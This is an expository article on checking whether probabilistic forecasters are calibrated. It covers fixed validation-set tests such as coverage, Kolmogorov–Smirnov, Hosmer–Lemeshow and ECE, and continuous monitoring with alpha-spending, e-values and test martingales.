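# Checking whether a deployed forecaster is calibrated: fixed validation sets and continuous monitoring with e-values

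## What calibration means and when it can be checked

A probabilistic forecaster assigns probabilities to future events, such as a 30% chance of rain tomorrow or a 2% chance that a borrower defaults within the year. The forecaster may be a person, a statistical formula or a neural network. Calibration is agreement between the stated probabilities and how often the events occur. Farmers, lenders, central banks and anyone else who uses a forecast to weigh costs and risks depend on that agreement.

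Engineers can derive error estimates for some systems from first principles. Learned models have no such guarantee, and Valentin (2026), in *Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications*, concludes that only testing against outcomes can support a claim that they are calibrated. A team can run such a test once, before it releases the forecaster, or keep testing while the forecaster is in use. These two checks need different data and usually test different claims.

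### Rain forecasts and temperature forecasts

Rain is the simple case because the outcome is yes or no. Dawid (1982), in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, takes all the days on which a forecaster gave a probability close to 30% and counts how many had rain. The forecaster is calibrated if the long-run share is 30% and the shares also match at 10%, 60% and every other probability the forecaster uses. Calibration is a property of a collection of forecasts and outcomes, so a single day can't settle whether a forecaster is calibrated, unless it rains after a forecast of 0% or stays dry after a forecast of 100%.

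A temperature forecaster has more to get right because each forecast is a whole distribution. Suppose the forecast for tomorrow's maximum is a normal distribution with a mean of 20°C and a standard deviation of 3°C. Its central 90% interval runs from 15.1°C to 24.9°C. Coverage is the share of outcomes that fall inside intervals of a stated level. If the forecaster is calibrated, then over many days about 90% of the maxima should fall inside that day's 90% interval, and about half inside the 50% interval.

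Correct coverage at one level leaves the other levels open. The probability integral transform (PIT) deals with all of them together. It is the forecast's cumulative probability at the value that occurred. For a normal forecast the recipe, as Farran (2026), in *When Your Model Stops Working*, gives it, is to subtract the mean from the outcome, divide by the standard deviation, and look up the result in the standard normal distribution, written Φ. If tomorrow's maximum turns out to be 23°C:

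PIT = Φ((23 − 20) / 3) = Φ(1) ≈ 0.84

The forecast had placed 84% of its probability at or below 23°C. A maximum of 14°C would have given Φ(−2), about 0.02.

When the forecaster is calibrated, the PIT values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so a tenth of outcomes fall below the forecast's 10% point, a fifth fall below its 20% point, and so on. The central 90% interval therefore contains 90% of outcomes, because an outcome lies inside it exactly when its PIT is between 0.05 and 0.95.

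Rain forecasts also have PIT values, but these are partly random. After a 30% forecast, a dry day receives a random number between 0 and 0.7 and a wet day one between 0.7 and 1. For yes-or-no events, PIT values are uniform exactly when the event occurs with the right frequency at every stated probability, as *Hierarchies of Calibration* (Resin, Yang and Gneiting, 2026) explains in its review of the competing definitions. For temperatures, uniformity is a weaker property than auto-calibration, the strongest definition in the review. Auto-calibration requires that whenever the forecaster issues a particular distribution, the outcomes follow that distribution. Outside the yes-or-no case, this is very hard to check in practice because a forecaster may never issue the same distribution twice, so most checks only test whether PIT values are uniform.

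A histogram of those values also gives hints about what is wrong. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, describe three shapes:

- A U shape often means that the distributions are too narrow. Outcomes land in the tails more often than the forecasts allow, which is overconfidence.
- A hump in the middle means that the distributions are too wide.
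- A slope means bias. If the forecasts run too warm, the outcomes sit low in the forecast distributions, and the bars are tallest on the left.

A forecaster with the right spread also produces a U shape if it is too warm on some days and too cold on others.

### From a histogram to a test

Even a perfect forecaster can produce an uneven histogram from a small sample, so a tester needs a way to distinguish chance variation from miscalibration. The null hypothesis, which is the claim being tested, is that the forecaster is calibrated. For example, if 84 of 100 independent temperature forecasts have 90% intervals that contain the outcome, the tester must judge whether chance could explain the shortfall from the expected 90.

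The p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. A forecaster whose intervals truly cover 90% would score 84 or fewer about 4% of the time, so the p-value for overconfidence is 0.04. (This is not the probability that the forecaster is calibrated, a common misreading.)

The false alarm rate, written alpha, is the probability of rejecting the null hypothesis when it is true. Such a rejection is a Type I error. A tester who chose an alpha of 5% in advance rejects the null hypothesis whenever the p-value is at or below 0.05, and so rejects it here.

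Power is the probability of rejecting the null hypothesis when it is false in a given way. With 100 cases and the same rule, the tester has about an 87% chance of catching a forecaster whose 90% intervals really cover 80% of outcomes. If the intervals cover 85%, the chance drops to about 43%. Power therefore depends on the particular fault and the sample size, and passing a low-power test is weak evidence of calibration.

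### Before release and in use

A validation set is a collection of cases that have known outcomes and that the developers kept out of training. The stream is the sequence of predictions and outcomes that arrives while the forecaster is in use.

| | Validation set | Stream |
|---|---|---|
| Time of the check | Once, before release | Continuously, during use |
| What it needs | A label for every case, a sample size fixed in advance, and cases that resemble those the forecaster will meet | Outcomes that arrive soon after the forecasts, and a test that tolerates repeated looks |
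| Claim it usually tests | Calibrated on average over a population | Calibrated at every step, given the past |
| Decision it serves | Approve the model or send it back | Raise an alarm, or carry on |

Monitoring a forecaster's current calibration requires prompt outcomes, which some forecasting problems don't provide. A forecast of tomorrow's maximum temperature can be checked tomorrow night, but it can take a year to learn whether a borrower defaults within a year. By then, the outcome shows how well calibrated the model was a year ago.

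A team approves a model once, with time to think, but may have to choose a response to an alarm on any day. *Which Loans, Not How Many* (Xu, 2026) describes this choice for a team monitoring a mortgage prepayment model. When interest rates fall, more borrowers refinance, and loans are paid off faster than the model predicts. The team must decide whether to adjust the overall level of the predictions or review the model itself, because its scores may no longer separate loans that prepay from those that do not.

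The false alarm rate of the test from the validation stage holds only for one look at a sample size fixed in advance, so rerunning the test every morning on the stream pushes the rate up. E-values are statistics designed to solve this problem by staying valid whenever the user stops.

### Calibrated on average, or calibrated at every step

"Calibrated on average" means that the PIT values are uniform, or the coverage correct, when the tester pools cases from a whole population. Pooling lets errors in opposite directions cancel. Take a temperature forecaster that runs too warm for 100 days and then too cold for the next 100, and count the PIT values in each quarter of the range:

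| | 0 to 0.25 | 0.25 to 0.5 | 0.5 to 0.75 | 0.75 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 100 days | 40 | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| Next 100 days | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 |
| All 200 days | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

The pooled histogram is exactly flat, so no test of these pooled counts could reject calibration, although the forecaster was wrong in the same direction for months at a time. A calibrated forecaster would rarely produce counts as lopsided as those of the first 100 days. The standard chi-squared test, which compares the counts with an even split, gives them a p-value of about 0.0002. Checking the coverage of the central 50% interval would not reveal the errors, even within each half, because 50 of every 100 outcomes fall in the middle two columns.

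Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel (2021), in *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration*, describe a forecaster who updates her model and plans to check its calibration after a year. If she waits, a bias that reverses halfway through the year may cancel out in the pooled data. If she notices the bias after six months and tests immediately, her ordinary p-value is no longer valid, because the data prompted her to stop there.

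Errors can also cancel out between different kinds of case. *Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) reports traffic-speed forecasts with a pooled calibration error of 0.008, although coverage at particular hours was off by as much as 38 percentage points.

A forecaster that is calibrated at every step is also calibrated on average, but the converse does not hold. In Arnold and colleagues' definition for next-day forecasts, each new PIT value must be uniform given all the earlier ones, so the earlier values don't help predict where the next outcome will fall within its forecast. The forecaster in the table fails this requirement because, after a few weeks of low PIT values, an observer could predict another low one.

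Suppose it rains on 30% of days overall, but on 65% of days that follow a wet day and 15% of days that follow a dry one. A forecaster who says 30% every day is calibrated on average and satisfies auto-calibration, but after a wet day the forecast is less than half the correct 65%. Dawid lets the tester select days by any rule that uses only information available the day before. He proves that a forecaster whose beliefs obey the laws of probability must expect to be calibrated on every such selection, provided the selection continues long enough. The constant forecast fails this test because the tester may select only days after rain.

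Teams usually match the type of claim to the type of data, but they don't have to. *A grouped calibration test for logistic regression* (2026) describes a statistic that hospital staff could update with each new patient. The statistic accumulates from the first day of deployment, so it still measures calibration over the whole period since then. To follow drift, the user has to restart it every month or quarter and test each period separately.

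A forecaster can also pass a step-by-step check even when its individual forecasts are wrong. Gneiting and colleagues simulate a forecaster, devised by the meteorologist Thomas Hamill, who assigns each forecast at random to one of three students. One student always aims too high, one aims too low, and the third aims correctly but states a spread that is 30% too wide. Every forecast is faulty, yet the cumulative distribution of the PIT values departs from uniform by at most 0.0032. Past values do not indicate which student comes next, so a monitor that uses only past PIT values has almost nothing to detect. Valentin recommends grouping forecasts by their stated spread, which would make the third student's error visible as a hump in the PIT histogram.

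### Calibrated and still uninformative

The forecaster who says 30% every day also never helps anyone decide which day to carry an umbrella, because the forecasts lack sharpness. Sharpness is how concentrated the forecast distributions are. It depends only on the forecasts, whereas calibration depends on both the forecasts and the outcomes.

In the same simulation, Gneiting and colleagues compare an ideal forecaster, who knows the current state of the atmosphere, with a climatological one, who issues the long-run distribution every time. Over 10,000 forecasts, the ideal forecaster's 90% intervals covered 90.0% of outcomes and the climatological forecaster's covered 90.7%. Both PIT histograms were essentially flat. Calibration alone therefore gives no reason to prefer either forecaster, although the ideal forecaster's intervals were narrower, averaging 3.29 units wide against 4.65. To rank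 them, a user needs a measure that also rewards sharpness, such as the logarithmic score, which penalises a forecaster for giving low probability to what happened. The ideal forecaster's average score was 1.41 and the climatological forecaster's was 1.75, where lower is better.

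## What a test on a fixed validation set proves

Tests on a validation set differ mainly in which faults they can detect. Each can provide evidence of miscalibration, but none can prove that a forecaster is perfectly calibrated.

### Coverage, one level at a time

The simplest check for forecasts of quantities such as temperature is the binomial test, which produced the p-value in the earlier example of 84 outcomes out of 100. If the forecaster is calibrated and the cases are independent, the number of outcomes inside the 90% intervals follows a binomial distribution. For a year of daily forecasts (N = 365), the expected count is 328.5, and a two-sided test at an alpha of 5% accepts counts from 317 to 339. Counts below this range suggest that the intervals are too narrow, and counts above it suggest that they are too wide. The test uses only whether each outcome fell inside its interval,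 so it also works for methods that output intervals without a full distribution.

A forecaster can pass at the 90% level and fail at the 50% level, so testers usually check several levels. Each extra test adds another chance of a false alarm. Ten independent tests at 5% would reject a calibrated forecaster about 40% of the time. Coverage tests share the same cases, which lowers that rate a little, but Valentin notes that it stays far above 5%. The Bonferroni correction divides alpha by the number of tests. With ten levels, each test runs at 0.5%, and the accepted range for the 90% intervals widens to about 312 to 344. This keeps the overall false alarm rate to at most 5%, no matter how the tests depend on one another.

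The correction reduces the test's power more than that guarantee requires. It adds up the separate false alarm probabilities, which gives the exact overall rate only if two tests never raise a false alarm on the same data. But every outcome inside a 50% interval also lies inside the 55% interval, and for a calibrated forecaster the two counts have a correlation of 0.90. False alarms at neighbouring levels therefore tend to occur together, so the true overall rate is below 5% and the accepted ranges are wider than necessary.

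### One test for all levels

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test replaces the separate tests with a single one whose threshold takes these correlations into account. For every value u between 0 and 1, the tester computes F(u), the share of PIT values at or below u. A calibrated forecaster should have F(u) close to u everywhere. The test statistic is the largest gap, and the tester rejects calibration when

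max |F(u) − u| > √( ln(2/α) / (2N) )

At an alpha of 5%, the right-hand side is about 0.071 for N = 365 and 0.136 for N = 100. For example, if 18% of a year's daily temperatures fell below the forecasts' 10th percentiles, the gap would be 0.08, so the forecaster would fail.

Valentin applies the same test to coverage by folding the PIT at 0.5. If U is the PIT, the folded value is V = |2U − 1|, and an outcome lies inside the central interval at level λ exactly when V is at most λ. The 23°C maximum in the earlier example had a PIT of 0.84, so its folded value is 0.68 and it lies on the edge of the 68% interval. The share of folded values at or below λ is the observed coverage at λ. One Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on the folded values therefore checks every central interval at once, with no penalty for checking more levels.

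Valentin presents the joint test as the more powerful choice, but this holds only for faults that appear at the central levels. Chance variation in coverage shrinks towards 0% and 100%, and the Bonferroni margins shrink with it, whereas the Kolmogorov–Smirnov band has the same width throughout. For 365 cases and an alpha of 5%, the largest shortfalls or excesses that each method accepts are roughly these, in percentage points:

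| Coverage level | Bonferroni, 18 levels | Kolmogorov–Smirnov |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7.8 | 7.1 |
| 70% | 7.2 | 7.1 |
| 90% | 4.7 | 7.1 |
| 95% | 3.4 | 7.1 |

A forecaster whose errors lie mostly in the tails can therefore fail the Bonferroni tests but pass the joint test, as happened in Valentin's weather example. A team that will use only the 95% intervals is better off testing only that level, without a correction.

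Small samples limit all of these tests. If the true spread of the outcomes is 10% larger than the forecaster states, coverage falls short by at most 4.6 percentage points at any level. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov band becomes that narrow only at about 860 cases.

### Yes-or-no events and the Hosmer–Lemeshow test

For events such as rain or default, testers usually compare counts directly. The Hosmer–Lemeshow test, a standard tool in medicine, sorts the cases by stated probability and divides them into groups, usually ten of equal size. In each group, the expected number of events E₁ is the sum of the stated probabilities, and E₀ is the expected number of non-events. With O₁ and O₀ for the observed numbers, the statistic adds up over the groups:

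C = Σ [ (O₁ − E₁)² / E₁ + (O₀ − E₀)² / E₀ ]

If a group of 100 borrowers has an average stated default probability of 10% and 16 of them default, the group adds 36/10 + 36/90 = 4.0 to the total. With ten groups of held-out cases, a calibrated forecaster's total exceeds 18.3 about 5% of the time.

This threshold comes from the chi-squared distribution with as many degrees of freedom as there are groups. If the developers fitted the model to the same cases, they must use two fewer degrees of freedom, and the threshold drops to 15.5. A tester who applied the lower threshold to held-out data would raise the false alarm rate from 5% to about 11%.

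The test's result can also depend heavily on how the forecasts are grouped. *A safe Hosmer-Lemeshow test* (Henzi, Puke and colleagues, 2022) applied 80 plausible groupings to one model's forecasts of default for 6,000 credit card holders in Taiwan, and the p-values ranged from 0.00 to 0.91. Even with ten equal-sized groups, four ways of forming them gave p-values of 0.00, 0.19, 0.26 and 0.67. Tied forecasts cause much of this variation, because borrowers with the same forecast can be split between groups in different ways.

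The range makes the test look a little worse than it is. Of the 80 groupings, 24 led to a rejection at the 5% level, but 16 of those came from a single method that lists defaulters first among tied borrowers. Few testers would do that on purpose, although a data file sorted by outcome could have the same effect. The other methods' 64 groupings produced 8 rejections. A tester could still choose a grouping that gives the result they want, so a team should fix the grouping before it sees the outcomes. Henzi and colleagues propose replacing the test with one based on e-values.

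### Expected calibration error and the limits of testing

Machine-learning researchers more often report the expected calibration error (ECE), the average absolute gap between the stated probability and the frequency of the event at that probability. Few cases share the same stated probability, so researchers sort them into bins, often 15 of equal width, and average the absolute gaps between each bin's mean forecast and its event frequency.

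The binned estimate has two opposite biases. Chance pushes it up, because even a perfectly calibrated forecaster shows gaps in individual bins, and absolute gaps can't cancel across bins. With 1,000 cases, ten equal bins and forecasts spread evenly from 0 to 1, such a forecaster has an ECE of about 3% on average. The estimate can also be too low, because errors within a bin do cancel. If the forecaster is too high near 0.61 and too low near 0.69, a bin from 0.6 to 0.7 may show no gap. Using more bins reduces this cancellation but adds noise. A tester therefore can't interpret an ECE of 3% without knowing what a calibrated forecaster would have scored on the same cases.

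*T-Cal* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2022) presents a test that removes the noise bias from a squared version of the calibration error. For each case, let d be the outcome (1 or 0) minus the stated probability. The usual estimate squares the average d in each bin. Expanding this square gives each case's own d², plus products of the d values from different cases. The d² terms are positive even under perfect calibration, so T-Cal subtracts them. The remaining products average zero for a calibrated forecaster and tend to be positive when cases in the same bin err in the same direction. The test is repeated with 2, 4, 8 and more bins, so the user doesn't have to choose a number, and alpha is divided among the repetitions.

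The raw ECE can rank models wrongly. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, Lee and colleagues rejected calibration for one recalibrated network with an estimated ECE of 0.62% but not for another with 1.13%. They also constructed a case in which the uncorrected squared error is smaller, on average, for a miscalibrated forecaster than for a perfect one. The miscalibrated forecaster is underconfident, so the true probabilities are closer to 0 or 1 than the stated ones. This makes the outcomes less random, and the drop in noise outweighs the calibration error.

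T-Cal controls false alarms whatever the shape of the miscalibration, but its power depends on that shape. Lee and colleagues prove that no test can reliably detect miscalibration that may switch direction arbitrarily fast as the stated probability changes. If the size of the error changes at a limited rate, the smallest error a test can reliably detect shrinks in proportion to n^(−2/5), where n is the number of cases, so halving it takes about 5.7 times as much data.

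Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues (2025), in *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?*, drop the smoothness assumption. They call a measure testable if a finite sample gives a reliable estimate of it for any distribution of the data, and actionable if a small value guarantees good decisions. ECE is actionable because a person who acts whenever the forecast reaches some threshold loses, on average, at most the ECE compared with the best reinterpretation of the forecasts.

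Without further assumptions, ECE is testable only if the model outputs a limited set of values. If no stated probability occurs twice, the tester sees only one outcome for each. Events may follow forecasts near 70% at random, seven times in ten, in which case the ECE is zero. Or the event may always follow a forecast of 0.7013 and never follow one of 0.7014, which makes the ECE large. The samples look alike in both cases. T-Cal can test ECE only because its smoothness assumption rules out the second case.

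Another measure, the distance from calibration, has the opposite weakness, since it is testable but not actionable. It is the distance between the forecasts and the nearest perfectly calibrated ones. Suppose it rains on 75% of days, and a forecaster says 74% before every wet day and 76% before every dry one. These forecasts are always within one percentage point of a calibrated constant forecast of 75%. Yet someone who takes an umbrella whenever the forecast is at least 75% will carry it on all the dry days and none of the wet ones.

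Rossellini and colleagues propose Cutoff Calibration Error as a compromise. For any interval of stated probabilities, the tester adds up outcome minus forecast over the cases in that interval and divides by the total number of cases, n. The measure is the largest absolute result over all intervals. It is testable without assumptions about the data, and it is actionable for people who act only above some threshold, because replacing the forecasts with any increasing function of them can improve decisions by at most twice the measured error. *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (2026) shows that converting the measure to protect against every possible reinterpretation of the forecasts slows the rate at which its estimation error shrinks from n^(−1/2) to n^(−1/3), and proposes a different measure that avoids most of this loss.

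"Testable" here means that Cutoff Calibration Error can be estimated accurately with enough data, but the proven guarantee is weak at ordinary sample sizes. With 95% confidence, the estimation error is at most about 22.4/√n, which is 0.22 for 10,000 cases. Lowering that bound to 0.02 would take about 1.3 million cases. The typical error is probably much smaller than this worst-case bound, but few teams could use the bound to certify a model.

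### Large samples reject useful models

With enough data, the opposite problem appears, because no real model is perfectly calibrated and a test of perfect calibration will eventually detect even tiny faults of the kind it checks for. Valentin calculates that if a forecaster's stated spread is too small by a fraction ε, the standardised test statistic grows like ε√(2N), where N is the number of cases. With 2,100 cases, the test therefore has about an even chance of rejecting a forecaster whose spread is 3% too small. That forecaster's 90% intervals still cover 89.0% of outcomes, a shortfall that would rarely matter.

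In *Honest calibration assessment for binary outcome predictions*, Dimitriadis, Dümbgen and colleagues (2022) built three models of the risk that a baby weighs less than 2,500 grams at birth and kept 1,000,000 US births for validation. The Hosmer–Lemeshow test rejected all three with p-values near zero, so the rejections alone could not distinguish between the models. Dimitriadis and colleagues then computed confidence bands for the true frequency at every stated probability, assuming only that the frequency never falls as the stated probability rises. For one model, the band shows that a stated risk of 5% corresponds to a true risk between 4.6% and 6.7%, which is close enough for a doctor to use. Another model was miscalibrated below 10%, the range that probably matters most for medical decisions.

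One remedy is to state a tolerance before testing. Valentin suggests between 1 and 5 percentage points of coverage, depending on the application. For 90% intervals and a tolerance of 2 points, the tester rejects only if the number of outcomes inside the intervals is too low for a true coverage of 88% or too high for 92%. With 10,000 cases, this moves the lower limit from about 8,941 to about 8,736, so a forecaster whose intervals cover 8,900 outcomes passes. In the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, the tester adds the tolerance to the width of the band. For yes-or-no events, *Goodness-of-Fit Tests and Calibration Machine-Learning Algorithms for Logistic Regression with Sparse Data* (2026) describes a modified Hosmer–Lemeshow test with a parameter that measures lack of fit independently of sample size.

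Under Valentin's rule, the null hypothesis is that the forecaster is acceptable, so a small sample favours approval. With 100 cases and the same 2-point tolerance, a forecaster whose 90% intervals really cover 82% of outcomes passes about two times in three. A regulator may prefer to reverse the test, making the null hypothesis that the miscalibration exceeds the tolerance and requiring the developer to supply evidence against it. Dimitriadis and colleagues' bands allow this kind of test, although they need at least 5,000 cases to be usefully narrow. A reversed binomial test at a single level needs fewer. A perfectly calibrated forecaster needs about 1,550 cases for an 80% chance of showing that its 90% intervals cover more than 88% of outcomes.

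Valentin's other remedy is to reject forecasters only for overconfidence, because intervals that are too narrow can lead a robot off a cliff, while intervals that are too wide only slow it down. The one-sided test on folded PIT values rejects only when coverage falls too far below the stated level, and its margin is slightly smaller, at 0.064 for 365 cases. A team whose forecaster fails can widen all its intervals until it passes, but this makes the forecasts less sharp.

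This test is deliberately insensitive to bias. Folding treats an outcome one standard deviation above the forecast the same as one a standard deviation below, so a forecaster that forecasts slightly too warm every day looks much like an unbiased one. Valentin considers this correct for a safety check, which is meant to determine whether the intervals are wide enough. A bias of 0.2 standard deviations lowers the coverage of 95% intervals only to 94.5%, but a bias of one standard deviation lowers it to 83%, which the test would detect in a sample of a few hundred. Users who rely on the central forecast also need the two-sided test on the unfolded PIT.

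### How far the verdict reaches

A test result applies only to the population and period the cases came from. If a lender validates a default model on borrowers from a year of low unemployment, the p-value doesn't account for how calibration might change in a recession. Adding more borrowers from the same year makes the result more precise but doesn't extend it to other conditions.

The thresholds also require independent cases. Forecast errors on consecutive days often share a cause, such as a heatwave that the model missed, so 365 days can provide less information than 365 independent cases. In an extreme case, if errors came in identical runs of five, the sample would have only 73 independent cases, and the correct Kolmogorov–Smirnov margin would be 0.159 instead of 0.071. A tester who used the smaller margin would reject calibrated forecasters far too often. Valentin expects the dependence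 to be weak enough in most sequential settings, but not for a robot's successive position estimates, which share most of their information.

Errors in different subgroups can cancel out, so the tester has to check each subgroup separately. The Bonferroni correction loses very little power here because the subgroups have no cases in common. Most of the lost power comes from the smaller samples. Splitting 365 forecasts into five groups leaves 73 in each, and with alpha divided by five, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov margin grows to 0.19. A test on a validation set large enough for an overall verdict may therefore miss all but gross errors in the groups that matter.

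Reusing the validation set weakens the result further. In the earlier example, a test on 100 cases had an 87% chance of detecting a forecaster whose 90% intervals cover only 80% of outcomes. If a team tests ten equally faulty versions and keeps any that passes, there is a 75% chance that at least one will pass, assuming the results are independent. Results on the same cases are correlated, which lowers that chance, but adjusting each version in response to the last failure raises it again.

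A validation set can't give a fair test of a model that was recalibrated on it. Isotonic regression, a common recalibration method, replaces the model's stated probabilities with a rising step function fitted to the outcomes. On the cases used for the fit, the new probability at each step equals the observed frequency. If those cases are grouped by step, the Hosmer–Lemeshow statistic is therefore zero, its best possible value, however badly the model performs on new cases.

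Henzi and colleagues avoided this by dividing their 30,000 credit card holders into three sets: 12,000 to fit the model, 12,000 to recalibrate it and 6,000 to test it. If a forecaster fails on the test set and its developers change it in response, they need new cases to test the next version.

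## Why repeated checks cause false alarms, and how e-values prevent them

Rerunning a validation test on the stream every morning raises its false alarm rate, because each run could produce a low p-value by chance, and one low p-value is enough to trigger an alarm.

### How fast the false alarm rate grows

Armitage, McPherson and Rowe calculated the size of the effect in 1969. They assumed that the null hypothesis is true and that a researcher repeats a 5% test after every new observation, stopping at the first significant result. Ludbrook (2003), in *Interim analyses of data as they accumulate in laboratory experimentation*, reproduces their false alarm rates:

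| Number of looks | Normally distributed measurements | Yes-or-no outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 19.4% | 5.5% |
| 20 | 24.8% | 10.7% |
| 50 | 32.0% | 17.1% |
| 100 | 37.4% | 22.7% |

The rates for yes-or-no outcomes are lower because very small samples can't give a significant result. If both outcomes are equally likely under the null hypothesis, even five identical outcomes in a row have a two-sided p-value of 0.06.

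For normal data, the first ten looks almost quadruple the false alarm rate, while the next ninety only double it again. Consecutive looks share most of their data, so they usually give the same result. The correlation between the test statistics after m and n cases is √(m/n), which is 0.995 for 99 and 100 cases but only 0.1 for 100 and 10,000. So looks at 100, 10,000 and 1,000,000 cases are almost independent tests, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm. A monitor with no end date has unlimited such chances, so the probability of at least one false alarm tends to 1. A lower threshold only delays this. *Always Valid Inference* (2015) warns that in online experiments, stopping when the p-value first drops below any fixed alpha can push the false alarm rate to 100% if the sample may grow without limit.

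### Planned looks and alpha-spending

A team that knows when it will check the data can adjust its threshold in advance. In 1974 Klim McPherson published a short table of corrected thresholds for doctors. *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis* (Gluud and Thorlund, 2025) credits the table with making the problem understandable outside statistics. For ten checks, a threshold of 1.07% at each check brings the overall false-alarm rate back to 5%. The stricter Bonferroni correction uses a threshold of 0.5%.

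The threshold can also change from look to look. DeMets and Lan (1994), in *Interim Analysis*, describe two standard schemes from clinical trials. For five equally spaced looks and an overall rate of 5%, they require roughly these p-values:

| Look | Pocock | O'Brien–Fleming |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.016 | 0.000005 |
| 2 | 0.016 | 0.0013 |
| 3 | 0.016 | 0.008 |
| 4 | 0.016 | 0.023 |
| 5 | 0.016 | 0.041 |

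The O'Brien–Fleming scheme makes early stopping very difficult, but its last threshold is close to 0.05, so it loses little power compared with a single test at the end.

Both schemes rely on a planned schedule of looks, which real trials don't always follow. The Beta-Blocker Heart Attack Trial, which enrolled 3,837 patients, planned seven looks with O'Brien–Fleming thresholds. At the sixth look the test statistic was 2.82, above the threshold of 2.23, and the trial stopped almost a year early. Critics later pointed out that the monitoring board had met on calendar dates, while the thresholds were designed for looks after equal numbers of deaths. They also asked what would have happened if the board had called extra meetings.

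Lan and DeMets developed alpha-spending in response. Before the trial starts, the team chooses a curve that sets how much of the 5% it may use by the time it has collected a given share of the planned data. Halfway through the planned data, an O'Brien–Fleming curve allows about 0.6 percentage points and a Pocock curve about 3.1. At each look, the team computes the threshold that keeps the total false alarm probability on the curve, so it doesn't have to fix the number or timing of looks in advance. A team could still cheat by looking more often when the results approach the threshold. DeMets and Lan report that this has very little effect with the usual curves, although deliberate abuse of a badly chosen curve can double the false alarm rate.

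Alpha-spending is a sound choice for a team that will review a forecaster on most Mondays for one year. But it requires the team to plan the total amount of data in advance, and many monitors run for as long as the forecaster stays in use. Once the planned data run out, the team has none of its 5% false-alarm allowance left for later checks.

### E-values and betting

An e-value is a non-negative statistic whose expected value is at most 1 under the null hypothesis. Large values are evidence against the null hypothesis because they are rare when it is true. For example, the probability that an e-value then reaches 20 is at most 1/20, since otherwise those cases alone would push the average above 1. Rejecting when a single e-value reaches 1/α therefore gives a false alarm rate of at most α.

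Suppose a forecaster issues 90% intervals for tomorrow's temperature, and the team suspects that they really cover only 80% of outcomes. The e-value that Valentin gives for this problem is a likelihood ratio. It divides the probability of what happened if coverage is 80% by its probability if coverage is 90%:

- for a hit (the outcome falls inside the interval), 0.80 / 0.90 = 8/9
- for a miss, 0.20 / 0.10 = 2

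If the forecaster is calibrated, the mean is 0.9 × 8/9 + 0.1 × 2 = 1, as the definition requires.

The monitor starts with evidence of 1 and multiplies it by the new factor each day. After h hits and m misses, the evidence is

E = (8/9)^h × 2^m

A miss doubles the evidence, and about six hits cancel a miss. The team raises an alarm when the evidence reaches 20, which corresponds to an alpha of 5%.

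This running product is a test martingale. If the forecaster is calibrated at every step, the next interval has a 90% chance of a hit whatever happened before, so the next factor has a mean of 1 and the expected value of tomorrow's evidence is today's evidence. Test martingales are the most common kind of e-process. An e-process is a running measure of evidence whose expected value under the null hypothesis is at most 1 at every stopping time. A stopping time is the moment chosen by a rule that uses only the data seen so far, such as "stop at the first alarm" or "stop when the last ten days look bad".

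The evidence can also be interpreted as the capital of a gambler who bets against the forecaster. *E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials* (Sokolova and Sokolov, 2026) traces this interpretation to work by Jean Ville in 1939. A bookmaker who trusts the 90% intervals offers odds of 9 to 1 against a miss. The gambler starts with $1 and each day stakes one ninth of the current capital on a miss. A hit leaves 8/9 of the capital. A miss wins nine times the stake, which doubles the capital. If the intervals really cover 90%, the odds are fair and no strategy makes money on average, so a gambler who turns $1 into $20 has good evidence that the odds are wrong. The gambler may change the stake from day to day, as long as they choose it before seeing the outcome.

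The bets are fair only if the forecaster is calibrated at every step. A forecaster that is right on average but misses in clusters can set off an alarm if a cluster comes early, because a run of five misses multiplies the evidence against calibration by 32. The team would then be right to conclude that the forecaster isn't calibrated at every step.

The example is also a one-sided test. If the intervals cover more than 90% of outcomes, the mean factor is below 1, so intervals that are too wide don't raise the false alarm rate.

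### Why the monitor can run for ever

Ville's inequality limits the probability that the evidence ever reaches the threshold. If the forecaster is calibrated,

P(E reaches 1/α at any time) ≤ α

The proof uses only the fairness of the bets:

1. Choose any final day, T, and let the gambler stop betting as soon as the capital reaches 1/α. If that never happens, the gambler plays until T.
2. Every bet is fair and not betting is fair too, so the expected capital on day T is still 1.
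3. If the capital reached 1/α before the end, the gambler finishes with at least 1/α. Otherwise the gambler finishes with at least 0. The expected capital is therefore at least (1/α) × P(the capital reaches 1/α by day T).
4. Since the expected capital is 1, that probability is at most α. This is true for every T, however large, so it is also true for a monitor that never ends.

The guarantee allows optional stopping, which means the team may stop for any reason based on the data so far. The team may check the data every hour, stop after a bad week, or continue past its planned end date. The guarantee is also exact at every sample size. Sokolova and Sokolov point out that standard thresholds for planned looks usually rely on a normal approximation, which can be poor at an early look with few cases.

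In the example, when the evidence crosses 20 it usually overshoots, so the true probability of ever raising a false alarm is about 4%.

Repeated p-values don't have this protection because the threshold stays at 0.05 while the opportunities keep coming. Evidence from a calibrated forecaster tends to shrink, which makes later false alarms less likely. After 100 forecasts with exactly 10 misses, it is about 0.026. From there it would have to grow almost 800-fold to reach 20, and by Ville's inequality the chance that this ever happens is at most 0.026/20, or 0.13%. (The same shrinkage delays the alarm if the forecaster deteriorates after a long calibrated period, so some monitors restart from time to time.)

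### How long an alarm takes

Because the evidence multiplies, its logarithm adds up, and the average change in the logarithm determines how quickly an alarm arrives. If the true coverage is 80%, the average change per forecast is

0.8 × ln(8/9) + 0.2 × ln 2 ≈ 0.044

An alarm requires the logarithm to reach ln 20, which is about 3.0, so it takes roughly 3.0/0.044, or 68 forecasts. At 85% coverage the average change is only 0.0039, and the same calculation gives nearly 800. The table shows the evidence when the share of misses exactly matches the true rate:

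| Forecasts so far | 90% coverage | 85% coverage | 80% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.48 | 1.1 | 2.4 |
| 60 | 0.11 | 1.3 | 14 |
| 100 | 0.026 | 1.5 | 85 |

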